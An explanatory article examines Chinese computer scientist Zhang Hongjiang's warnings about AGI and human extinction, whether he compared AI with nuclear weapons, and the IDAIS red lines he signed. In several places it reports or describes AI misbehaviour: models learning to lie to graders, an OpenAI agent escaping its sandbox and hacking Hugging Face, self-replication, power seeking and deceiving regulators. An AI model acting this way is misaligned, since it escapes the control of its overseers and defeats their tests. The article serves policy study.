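# Zhang Hongjiang on AGI, human extinction and the comparison with nuclear weapons

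## Who is Zhang Hongjiang, and what has he said about AI and human extinction?

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist, company executive and investor. In 2018 he founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源), a non-profit research institute. In March 2024 he said at a state-run conference in Beijing that artificial general intelligence might lead to human extinction, and he was still publicly warning about AI in September 2026.

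His own research was in multimedia, on how computers can analyse videos and images and how people can search large collections of them by what the pictures show. He took a first degree at Zhengzhou University and a doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark, then worked in Singapore. In 1995 he joined HP Labs in Silicon Valley, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Four years later he returned to China, where he helped start Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and became a chief technology officer at Microsoft. From 2011 to 2016 he ran Kingsoft, a Chinese software company. Since 2017 he has been a partner at Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm with a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He usually appears in public as BAAI's "founding chairman".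 The title seems to refer to his part in setting up the institute, since Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, as chairman.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or 通用人工智能, the term Zhang usually uses) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people or better, unlike older programs that could do only one thing, such as translate or play chess. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) lists an "irreversible loss of human control", large-scale social harm and malicious use among the dangers of advanced AI. People could lose control of a system without dying out, but in most arguments that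 AI might cause extinction, people lose control of it first.

Zhang's case also rests on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. A common form of the law is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Steady improvement therefore requires developers to keep multiplying the inputs. If b is 0.05, doubling the computing power lowers the error by about 3.4 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power.

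### The speech of 24 March 2024

Zhang gave his fullest account of the danger at the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing hosted by the Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet. The organisers describe the forum as a platform serving the central leadership's decisions, and a deputy director of the centre chaired Zhang's session. The record is a Chinese summary by Liu (2024), in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* ("Symposium on AI Development and Governance"). Liu paraphrases Zhang instead of quoting him, so the summary is good evidence for his argument but less reliable for his exact words.

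Zhang began with a robot that used a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text). Told to pick out an extinct animal from a table of toys, it chose the dinosaur over the lion and the bird. Earlier robots could fetch an object by name but could not act on an abstract idea. Zhang attributed the change to scale. He argued that language models trained on a few billion pieces of data could solve only some of the standard problems of language processing, while those trained on more than 500 billion could solve nearly all of them, and that the same growth made the models general. He also described what he called a new Moore's law, after the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate: a new generation of models appears every one to two years, training costs fall to a quarter every 18 months, and the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every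 four months, or to a thousandth over a year.

Zhang then cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, who had been reconsidering the field since March 2023. Hinton argued that a digital system stores what it learns as a long list of numbers, which engineers can copy exactly to another system or to the next generation, whereas people have to teach slowly through speech and writing. He concluded that digital computation was already more efficient than biological computation, and Zhang inferred that AGI would soon surpass human intelligence in every respect.

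Zhang then described human learning ability as a nearly flat line over time and the learning ability of machines as an exponential curve. Once the curves cross, he argued, people can no longer catch up, and when machines eliminate jobs, newer machines take the new work. He feared mass unemployment, but his greatest fear was AI that can improve itself, which he linked to deeper risks to humanity, up to a global catastrophe and possibly extinction. He called for immediate, decisive action: red lines (behaviours that no AI system should ever show), research into techniques that keep systems from crossing them, and cooperation between countries on technology, law and governance.

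The comparison between digital and biological learning comes from Hinton, whom Zhang credited. Liu's summary presents the account of scaling, the two curves and the emphasis on self-improvement as Zhang's own, although the curves illustrate Hinton's conclusion.

The lines cross in Zhang's picture because he chose an exponential curve for the machines, and any exponential that keeps growing will eventually overtake any straight line, whatever the starting points. The argument still needs evidence that machine learning will keep growing exponentially, and that one scale can measure "learning ability" in both people and machines. The summary has no measurements of either curve, and no date or probability for the catastrophe.

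A wider gap in the argument is between fast learning and human extinction. A system could learn far faster than people and still do what they ask. To get from superior ability to disaster, the argument needs a premise about what the system aims at, or about why people would fail to correct it. Hinton later argued, in December 2025, that an AI with deeply embedded "maternal instincts" would go on caring about people even if it could rewrite its own code (Zhao, 2025). On that view, self-improvement is dangerous only in a system whose values were wrong or shallow to begin with. A premise about aims is also central to *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Zhang, 2024), in which Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University (not Zhang Hongjiang) attribute most of the current problem to systems whose goals deviate from the intended ones.

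However, Zhang claimed only that extinction *may* follow, which needs less support than a claim that it will. It is enough that nobody yet knows how to guarantee a powerful system's aims, and that people have less time to find a mistake in those aims if the system rewrites itself. This is a reasonable way to complete the speech's argument, though it is not in Liu's summary.

Bit Wise published an English translation of a transcript from the same month, recording a panel discussion in Beijing. In a remark about nuclear power, Zhang argued for more spending on safety "because this technology may also lead to human extinction". He said it in passing, as something his listeners would not find outlandish. He was scheduled to give a keynote at a university in Shanghai in April, which NYU Shanghai's *AI for Society* (2024) advertised with the question of how critical AI safety is to humanity.

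### The dispute over scaling

If scaling stops short of AGI, most of this argument loses its urgency. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known critic of the idea that scaling will lead to AGI. He holds that models that learn from large amounts of text will not reach human-level intelligence. Zhou Zhonghe, the evolutionary biologist who moderated the Beijing panel, put this view to Zhang.

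Zhang warned that he might offend someone, then said that people who expect the route to hit its limits soon "are actually not real practitioners", and that anyone who did the work would believe in the scaling law. This is a poor argument, and a strange one to use against LeCun. His second answer was more careful. He said he respected LeCun, but that LeCun's claim that data-driven systems do not really reason or learn depended on LeCun's definition, and "by my definition, we're moving in that direction". The nearest obstacle he could see was a shortage of data.

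His evidence was Sora, the video generator that OpenAI had shown a month earlier. In one clip, a car drives up a rough mountain road, keeps to the right and turns naturally, although nobody had programmed the rules of the road or the laws of motion. Zhou thought this might be mere imitation. Zhang replied with the physicist Richard Feynman's saying that one cannot understand what one cannot create, and asked whether being able to create something didn't mean that one understood it. That doesn't follow, because Feynman's saying makes creation necessary for understanding, while Zhang's argument needs it to be sufficient.

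Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, agreed with him in part. Li saw no limit to scaling yet, but thought that Sora processed pixels without properly identifying which ones formed a car and which a road. He also thought that large models might never reproduce some parts of human intelligence. LeCun had told Li that the models lacked a "world model", an internal picture of how physical things behave. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, asked whether the whole industry might have overlooked a better approach. Zhang compared the dominant design, the transformer, to alternating current, which had replaced direct current in nearly everything except batteries.

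Other Chinese scientists share some of LeCun's doubts. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, Yuan (2025) reported that Zhu, an AI researcher, argued that China should not copy America's focus on language models that need large amounts of data and computing power, and should also try modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data.

By December 2025 Zhang had softened his views on scaling and the transformer. *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (zhangxinyue, 2025), an account of a conference conversation on the business site TMTPost, reports him saying that scaling was less efficient than three to five years before and that its curve had flattened, but that it was "far from reaching its limit". He cited the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the extra performance was still worth more than the extra investment. He also thought that scaling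 had only just begun for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He now described the transformer as the most effective design so far but not the only possible one, and he named LeCun among the people whose work on world models looked promising.

This seems to conflict with another remark from the same conversation, that AI's IQ was already passing that of humans and "improving exponentially". The two can both be true if reasoning models have started a new, steeper curve as the old one levels off, but Zhang did not say so explicitly. Later results have supported him on part of the dispute. In September 2026 he pointed to general-purpose models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without special training. That makes it hard to argue that such systems cannot reason, though it does not show that they can do everything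 else AGI requires.

### Deception and unintended harm

The premise about aims was missing from Zhang's March 2024 speech but appears in his later remarks, first as a worry about deception. The Financial Times interview *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (27 June 2024) quotes him in its headline as saying that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans", and the line beneath gives his view that international collaboration is key. Eulerpool's *Zhang Hongjiang*, a second-hand summary, adds that he spoke of existential risks from more powerful systems, such as an ability to replicate and improve themselves.

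In December 2025 Zhang said that as models learn to optimise for rewards, "there is a risk they may develop lying behaviors". Developers often train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards whatever scores well. If a false answer that convinces the grader scores as well as a true one, or better, training strengthens the habit of giving it, even if nobody intends this. Deception also matters for loss of control, because people decide whether to correct a system largely by questioning and testing it, and those checks are less reliable if the model has learned to satisfy its testers.

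During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. OpenAI admitted this, according to *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate* (Wu, 2026). Zhang discussed the case in an interview at a forum in Singapore on 24 September 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *专访张宏江*, "Interview with Zhang Hongjiang"). He feared that AI had probably already crossed some of the red lines. The amount of damage mattered less to him than the fact that the designers had meant no harm. He distinguished misuse by bad people, malice built into a model's design, and accidental damage by a model with a harmless purpose. The accidental kind frightened him most, because such a model can "design its own behaviors without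 realizing the risks involved" (English version of the interview, Yicai Global, 2026, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*).

This is a better argument than the two curves. It needs no hostile machine and no forecast of when AGI will arrive, only a capable system that pursues a task by means its makers did not foresee. A break-in at a software platform is still a very long way from extinction, and Zhang did not pretend otherwise: frontier models, he told Cheng, were not yet that "crazy", and what worried researchers was how fast their abilities were rising. He expected agents to gain longer memories and, it seems, the ability to evolve by themselves, both of which he thought would add to the risk. (Cheng's text has 自我净化, "self-purification", very likely a slip for the similar-sounding 自我进化, "self-evolution".)

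His view of open models has changed as well. At the 2024 panel he stressed that outsiders can inspect an open-source model more easily than a closed one, and he wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release. In 2026 he stressed that anyone can download an open model's weights and retrain it, which makes it easier to misuse.

### Work, and what he hopes for

Zhang separates the danger of extinction from the loss of jobs, and he speaks about jobs with fewer qualifications. In December 2025 he said that earlier revolutions moved people from farms to factories and then to offices, whereas "super intelligence is fundamentally eliminating work itself", because it replaces the thinking that had always let people move to other work. He expected lorry drivers, journalists and junior analysts to lose their jobs without equivalent new ones appearing, and income inequality to grow.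 The remedies under discussion included a universal basic income, and he showed some interest in the American plan for children's investment accounts, which would give people a share in the growth instead of a fixed payment.

Zhang is also optimistic about the technology. In the speech where he raised extinction, he called large models the start of a fourth technological revolution, after the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions, and said they would bring new industries and easier lives. In December 2025 he thought general-purpose robots were five to ten years away, and told students to cultivate curiosity and creativity, which he believed AI could not replicate. That advice is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that AGI would soon surpass people in every respect.

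He told Cheng in 2026 that mathematicians' worries about AI were normal, since computers had once freed researchers from laborious engineering calculations in much the same way. He also denied that data centre construction was a bubble. He likens AI to fire and electricity more than to the personal computer or the mobile internet, and says spending on its data centres takes no larger a share of the economy than railway building did in the nineteenth century. An investor in technology companies might be expected to say this, but his wish to shift effort from making models more capable to testing whether they are safe is less expected from an investor.

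## Did he compare AGI with nuclear weapons?

Zhang Hongjiang has not equated AGI with nuclear weapons in any known remark, in Chinese or English. He may have done so without it being found, since he speaks often and some of his meetings are private. He has drawn a lesson for AI from nuclear power stations and signed a statement that recalls how the world avoided nuclear war. Other Chinese scientists have come closer to the comparison that people attribute to him, and one of them shares his surname.

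Eulerpool's summary of Zhang's 2024 interview with the Financial Times contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear power stations and safety budgets

The closest match to the reported comparison is in the March 2024 panel discussion that Bit Wise translated. The Intellectual (知识分子), a Chinese non-profit organisation that runs discussions of science and its governance, hosted the panel. The moderator, Zhou Zhonghe, asked how to deal with the safety risks of open-source models. Zhang answered that closed models carry risks too. He then said he had once heard at a closed-door meeting on AI that 95 per cent of research and development spending on nuclear power plant equipment goes into safety, a claim that surprised him but that he believed. He called this a revelation for AI and asked whether the field shouldn't spend 10 or 15 per cent on safety, when AI "may also lead to human extinction".

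The word "also" could mean "as nuclear technology might", or only "besides the good it does". On the first reading, Zhang did put AI next to nuclear technology as a threat to the species. That would be odd in a remark about power stations, because a reactor accident can ruin a region but cannot end humanity, although a nuclear war conceivably could. However, Bit Wise's translation is machine-assisted and was manually checked only for obvious errors, so a single adverb is weak evidence. On either reading, he was comparing what the AI and nuclear power industries spend on safety.

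At the ratio Zhang had heard, 95 per cent of a research budget would go to safety. He asked his Beijing audience for 10 to 15 per cent, though he had already signed a demand that developers spend at least a third, more than twice as much. He may have meant 10 per cent as a minimum that nobody could decently refuse. Chinese experts were debating minimum funding levels for AI safety that spring, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and some wanted much more. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's present chairman, has called for as much investment in handling the risks as in development, though according to Logogram he doubted it would happen.

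Zhang did not name the meeting or give a source for the 95 per cent, and there seems to be no published figure that supports it. Any such figure would depend heavily on what counts as safety. Almost every part of a reactor, from the cooling pumps to the containment building, has some bearing on safety, so a broad definition could produce a very high percentage. AI has the same problem, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, and a company could count the cost as either safety or product development.

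The argument does not depend on the exact number, since any share well above 15 per cent would support the request. A weaker point is that it compares industries at different stages. Engineers settled the basic designs of power reactors decades ago, so much of the research on them now naturally goes into safety. A laboratory still trying to build AGI has to spend far more on making it work at all, so reactor research in the 1950s would be a fairer comparison. The comparison works better for regulation. The operator of a nuclear plant must satisfy a regulator before switching it on, and Zhang's proposal to certify models before release would be a similar rule.

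### The Cold War sentence

Earlier that month, on 10 and 11 March, Zhang had taken part in the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024). *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists him among the statement's major signatories.

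The signatories warned that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They then recalled that scientists and governments had coordinated in the depths of the Cold War and "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and wrote that humanity "again needs to coordinate". They were comparing two efforts at cooperation. The comparison implies that the dangers belong in the same class, since people would be unlikely to bring up thermonuclear war over a minor problem. But the signatories did not claim that AI was as destructive as a hydrogen bomb, or that it would do its damage in a similar way. The only other mention of such weapons in the statement is the signatories' request that no AI system substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

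Silicon UK's news report *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) correctly described a comparison between two joint efforts, but it sharpened the wording slightly. It changed the original's "international scientific and governmental" work to "bilateral" work, and the thermonuclear catastrophe to a "world-ending nuclear conflict". Shortening this further to "Chinese scientist compares AI with nuclear war" would lose the comparison between joint efforts. Zhang's signature is good evidence that he accepted the original sentence, but not that he wrote it or would have chosen the Cold War as his own example.

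### Comparisons by other people

Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤), the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, made a much more striking remark. Speaking of AI in 2023, he said that "every technology is like nuclear technology", and that if humanity had had the choice, it might have done best never to discover dangerous materials such as uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin put the quotation near the top of their collection of Chinese views. The remark falls short of equating AGI with nuclear weapons, since he was talking about technology in general and named two radioactive elements, one of which, radium, has never been a bomb material. A hurried reader could still take it as that comparison.

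Readers could easily credit the remark to Zhang Hongjiang by mistake, though no source documents such a mix-up. English-language reports often shorten both his name and Ya-Qin Zhang's to "Zhang". Both men founded or led AI institutes in Beijing and signed the Beijing statement, and Wasil and Durgin name them one after the other among its signatories. Wasil and Durgin also quote a third Zhang, the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Bo, on ethics. Ya-Qin Zhang is more closely tied to the dialogues than Zhang Hongjiang, as one of the four scientists who launched them, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

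Zhang may also have been confused with Huang Tiejun, who has also been chairman of BAAI. Huang has distinguished dangers that strike suddenly and alarm everyone, such as the explosion of the first atomic bomb, from those that build up unnoticed, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. A report that "the chairman of BAAI" had compared AI with the atomic bomb might have been about him. It would have been a poor summary of Huang's view too, because he placed the flood of low-quality text from language models among the slow dangers.

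In China, a comparison with nuclear weapons can also be a call to develop AGI faster. In March 2023 Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher who doubts the American route to AGI, proposed to China's top political advisory body that the country treat AGI as the present-day equivalent of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Zhu was stressing AGI's strategic importance.

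The best-known statement to mention AI, extinction and nuclear war together is a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on 30 May 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed. It is unclear whether Zhang Hongjiang did. If so, he endorsed a list of priorities that somebody else had drafted and that included pandemics as well as nuclear war.

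Zeng explained the list to Chinese readers a few days later in an article by Zeng, Chen and Li (2023), *AI会灭绝人类?* ("Will AI Wipe Out Humanity?"). He wrote that pandemics, nuclear war and AI are all hard to foresee accurately, spread widely, concern the interests of all humanity and may kill on a large scale. These are similarities of scale and don't explain how the harm would come about. For AI, Zeng described two different routes. A future superintelligence might regard people the way people regard ants. A present-day system might endanger people because it doesn't understand what a human being is, or what life and death are. He considered this nearer danger more urgent. Nuclear war is also hard to predict, but only because nobody knows whether or when it will start, while the effects of the bombs are well understood.

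### How good is the comparison?

AGI resembles nuclear weapons in the scale of harm it could cause, and rival governments may be unable to protect themselves separately from either. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that some of the most serious risks of advanced AI cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

It is less clear that rivals would negotiate for the same reason. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, likened talks between the United States and China on AI to the nuclear talks of the Cold War. The political scientist Zheng Yongnian recalled this in Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian* and hoped that the new talks would not become another nuclear negotiation. He noted that Washington and Moscow negotiated because each could destroy the other. AI does not put governments under quite the same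 pressure. In the kind of accident that Zhang Hongjiang fears most, the first victim could be the country that built the model. A government that believes in that danger has a reason to be careful whatever its rival does. But it has to believe in the danger first, whereas Moscow already knew that American missiles worked.

AI and nuclear weapons also differ in how quickly they cause harm. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, accepts that AI needs urgent policies but objects to equating it with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It argues that equating them encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate after the explosions, even in countries that had taken no part in the war. That comparison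 fits slow social damage better than it fits the fear of a system suddenly escaping control.

The most thorough Chinese critique is *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Overcoming the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They disagree with Kissinger, with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and with António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who in July 2023 called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They do not criticise Zhang Hongjiang.

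Su and Jia accept that both technologies are powerful and could lead to catastrophe, but think the likeness is mostly superficial. People group AI with nuclear technology because each stood out from everything else in its time, which doesn't mean the two have much in common. Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a few well-defined uses, while AI grows through open sharing and has uses that nobody can list in advance. In this respect they find AI closer to solar power, which spreads without central direction. They argue that the risks differ too, because nuclear regulators know what the danger is but may not know where it is, whereas with AI, regulators, developers and everyone else are equally ignorant of both.

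They also object to the idea that two superpowers could settle matters between themselves. The Soviet and American blocs hardly traded with each other, whereas China and the United States depend on each other's economies, and many other countries and companies are involved in AI. Arms control also gained much of its momentum from scares such as the Cuban missile crisis, and AI has had nothing comparable. Su and Jia fear that talk of non-proliferation would remind latecomers to AI of the treaty that bars most states from having nuclear weapons, giving them a reason to rush ahead before similar rules arrive. They suspect that some American hawks use the Cold War comparison to win support for a harder line on China.

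The best reply to Su and Jia's description of the technology is that it fits the use of AI better than the making of the most powerful models. At the March 2024 panel, Zhang described how the pursuit of computing power had turned into a contest for data centres, and then for electricity. Governments can find and count large data centres, much as inspectors count centrifuges. Su and Jia partly agree, since they would regulate the components through which AI spreads instead of its finished forms, and they observe that computing power became a bottleneck only with large language models. But the likeness to uranium ends once training is over, because a finished model is a file, and whoever gets hold of it can copy it for almost nothing.

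The shared ignorance they describe is, if anything, an argument for Zhang's safety budget, because if nobody knows where the danger in a new model lies, somebody has to pay to find out. Most of their critique doesn't apply to his remark about power stations, which doesn't depend on secrecy, superpowers or a treaty.

The Beijing statement is less open to Su and Jia's objection about who should take part than its Cold War sentence suggests. The IDAIS signatories asked for multilateral institutions that would govern AGI "safely and inclusively" and share its benefits broadly. But they also wanted countries to earn access to global markets by meeting common standards, checked by an international audit, and they wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from proliferating. A country without a large AI industry might ask who would write the standards. Su and Jia are right to worry about this,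 even though the statement promises inclusiveness.

They are less convincing about fear. They want scholars to reassure the public, partly because most of the alarm about AI has come from experts' warnings rather than actual disasters. The same would be true of any disaster that had not happened yet, and nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. They also hold that politics and storytelling shape what people count as a risk. That is plausible, but another Tsinghua CISS commentary rightly adds that admitting people construct their ideas of AI risk "doesn't mean denying reality", and that technical safeguards remain essential. A bad analogy is poor evidence of danger, but exposing it does not reduce the danger. Zhang's own case at the China Development Forum for the possibility of extinction rests on machines that improve themselves, and does not depend on the comparison with nuclear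 weapons.

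## What part did he play in the talks between Chinese and Western scientists?

Zhang signed the statements of the first three International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), but he did not start the series. The institute he founded, BAAI, helped to host the Beijing meeting in March 2024, and the list of red lines he signed there begins with self-improving machines. BAAI had been giving Western safety researchers a Chinese audience before the dialogues began, most visibly at its annual conference in June 2023.

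### The June 2023 conference

BAAI held the conference in Beijing on 9 and 10 June, with some speakers appearing by video. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reported that more than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, including people from Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the conference focused particularly on AI risks and ethics. The second day had a forum on safety and alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. A programme published the day before, LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; the writer Brian Christian; and Hinton, who gave the closing speech. It also lists Zhang, as BAAI's chairman.

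Altman predicted that AGI would surpass human expertise in almost every field within ten years, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023). According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he proposed international standards, verifiable ways of building trust between countries, and more sharing of safety research. Russell said that AI could greatly improve life around the world or destroy civilisation, and called on governments to regulate it. Hinton thought superintelligence might come much sooner than he had believed, and could not see how to stop such systems from becoming extremely good at deceiving people. LeCun disagreed and argued that engineers could keep future systems safe by designing their goals properly.

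Hinton also contrasted ordinary digital computing, in which a network's knowledge outlasts the machine it runs on, with a kind that uses less energy but ties the knowledge to one piece of hardware. Nine months later, Zhang credited Hinton with a similar comparison between digital and biological learning, so he may have taken it from this talk.

The reports by Synced and Bloomberg do not show whether Zhang asked Altman any questions or what he may have said to him. As chairman of the host institute, Zhang was an obvious person to ask questions after Altman's speech, but Synced reported only Altman's side of the session, and *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, Zheng's Bloomberg story from the same day, did not mention Zhang. The two reports also disagree about Altman's words. Zheng quotes him as saying that China has some of the best AI "talent", while Synced has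 "systems". Zheng's version makes more sense, since Altman was arguing that alignment needed the best minds in the world. Synced also has him discussing "API governance", where he almost certainly meant AGI. Zhang had, however, talked about AGI safety in public with Russell, in a conversation about Russell's book *Human Compatible* at a Chinese AI conference.

The conference covered more than danger. BAAI released Wu Dao 3.0, a family of open models, there. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, gave a keynote on how ChatGPT was bringing about a new industrial revolution, according to a news report that CSIS translated as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. But the speakers also included three of the four scientists who would convene the first dialogue that October: Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University,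 and Ya-Qin Zhang.

### His role in the dialogues

The fourth convener was Yoshua Bengio. The dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, organised it with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and named the conveners in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the same four. Zhang Hongjiang is not among them, so calling him a "co-convener" overstates his role. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists him as one of 19 signatories. The "Prof. Zhang" whom CHAI quotes on the need to invest heavily in safety research is Ya-Qin Zhang.

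His signature on the Oxford statement is still important because he signed it five months before his speech about extinction. The signatories saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether, and wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

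Zhang probably got his comparison with nuclear power stations from a Western colleague, and he seems to have heard it at the Oxford meeting. In September 2026 he told Cheng that a Berkeley professor at the first dialogue had asked the participants what share of research spending on nuclear power stations goes into safety. Cheng guessed 95 per cent, the same figure Zhang had mentioned at the Beijing panel in 2024, when he said only that he had heard it at a closed-door meeting. Zhang added that such plants cannot be allowed to fail, and that a single accident at Chernobyl had brought decades of disaster. The professor may have been Russell, though Dawn Song, who also teaches at Berkeley, signed the statement too.

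His part in the second dialogue was larger. BAAI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, held it in Beijing in March 2024, and Zhang signed the statement alongside Huang Tiejun and BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan. Bit Wise and Cheng both describe Zhang as one of the people who drafted it, but there is no way to tell which sentences, if any, were his. On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which does not name them or record any promise.

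Zhang signed again in Venice in September 2024. He may also have signed the statements from Shanghai in July 2025 or London in April 2026, but nothing confirms that he did. The organisers' profile of him mentions no statement after Venice. This is only weak evidence that he didn't sign in Shanghai, since their profiles of Hinton and Yao also leave out that meeting, and both men were there. For London, Tsinghua IIIS names the four conveners but not the numerous other researchers it mentions.

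### The five red lines

At Oxford the signatories had called for red lines without naming any. They said that if a system crossed one, its operators should immediately shut down the system and every copy of it, and that governments should cooperate to make sure this was always possible. In Beijing the IDAIS signatories listed red lines but described the list as incomplete.

| Red line | What no AI system should do |
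|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, "without explicit human approval and assistance"; building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | Make it "substantially" easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons |
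| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines |

The fifth line protects the rest, because regulators cannot enforce the other four against a system that reliably misleads the people testing it.

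To keep systems from crossing the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register every model and training run above a certain size or level of ability, and to have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, instead of regulators having to show that they would. The evidence could be rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also wanted testing methods to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a line. The Beijing list did not repeat the Oxford statement's demand for immediate shutdown, which is very hard to meet for open models like those BAAI releases, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

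The power-seeking line restricts what a system does, while those on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict what it is able to do, so a system could cross one of the latter without ever having misbehaved. That is sensible if a first offence might be too serious to recover from, but it makes the lines harder to apply. Whether a model can copy itself, for example, depends partly on its skill and partly on whether its owners have secured the file that contains it, so the same model could cross the line in one company's data centre but not in another's.

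"Unduly" is the weakest word in the list, but the signatories could hardly have left it out. A flat ban would cover an agent that slightly increases its power by renting a server or asking for a password to finish its work, and a popular chatbot that gains influence whenever somebody takes its advice. But the word requires somebody to decide how much power is due, and the signatories did not say who. One workable reading is that a system crosses the line when it takes access or resources that nobody authorised it to have. By that standard, the OpenAI agent that left its sandbox in July 2026 probably crossed it. It is less clear that the agent crossed the line on cyberattacks, which requires serious harm or the ability to cause it. Zhang thought the amount of damage was irrelevant, so his view of the case is stricter than the wording he signed.

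The phrase "without explicit human approval and assistance" looks more precise, and it matters more because self-improvement was Zhang's greatest fear. Taken literally, it requires both approval and assistance, so a laboratory that approved a fully automated research programme without helping it further would cross the line.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes and the company had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind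 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

DeepMind seems not to have crossed the line, since its staff approve the work and still do a good deal of it. If each change counts as an improvement, though, the other 12 per cent of changes are already improvements made without human assistance. If only a finished model counts, there are none yet, and the signatories did not say which they meant. The wording also does not say how far human assistance can fall before the line is crossed. The human share could drop from 88 per cent to 50 and then to 5, and the company could still truthfully say that people were assisting. Approval is easier to check, because either somebody gave it or nobody did, but a manager could give it once for a whole year of automated work. A company could therefore easily satisfy the red line that addresses Zhang's greatest fear on paper while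 the thing he fears was happening.

### What became of them

The five IDAIS statements are not binding. The scientists signed as individuals, without committing their governments or employers to anything. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that unofficial meetings such as those at Ditchley and Beijing informed later official negotiations. That is plausible given who attended, but "informed" could mean that the meetings had very little influence.

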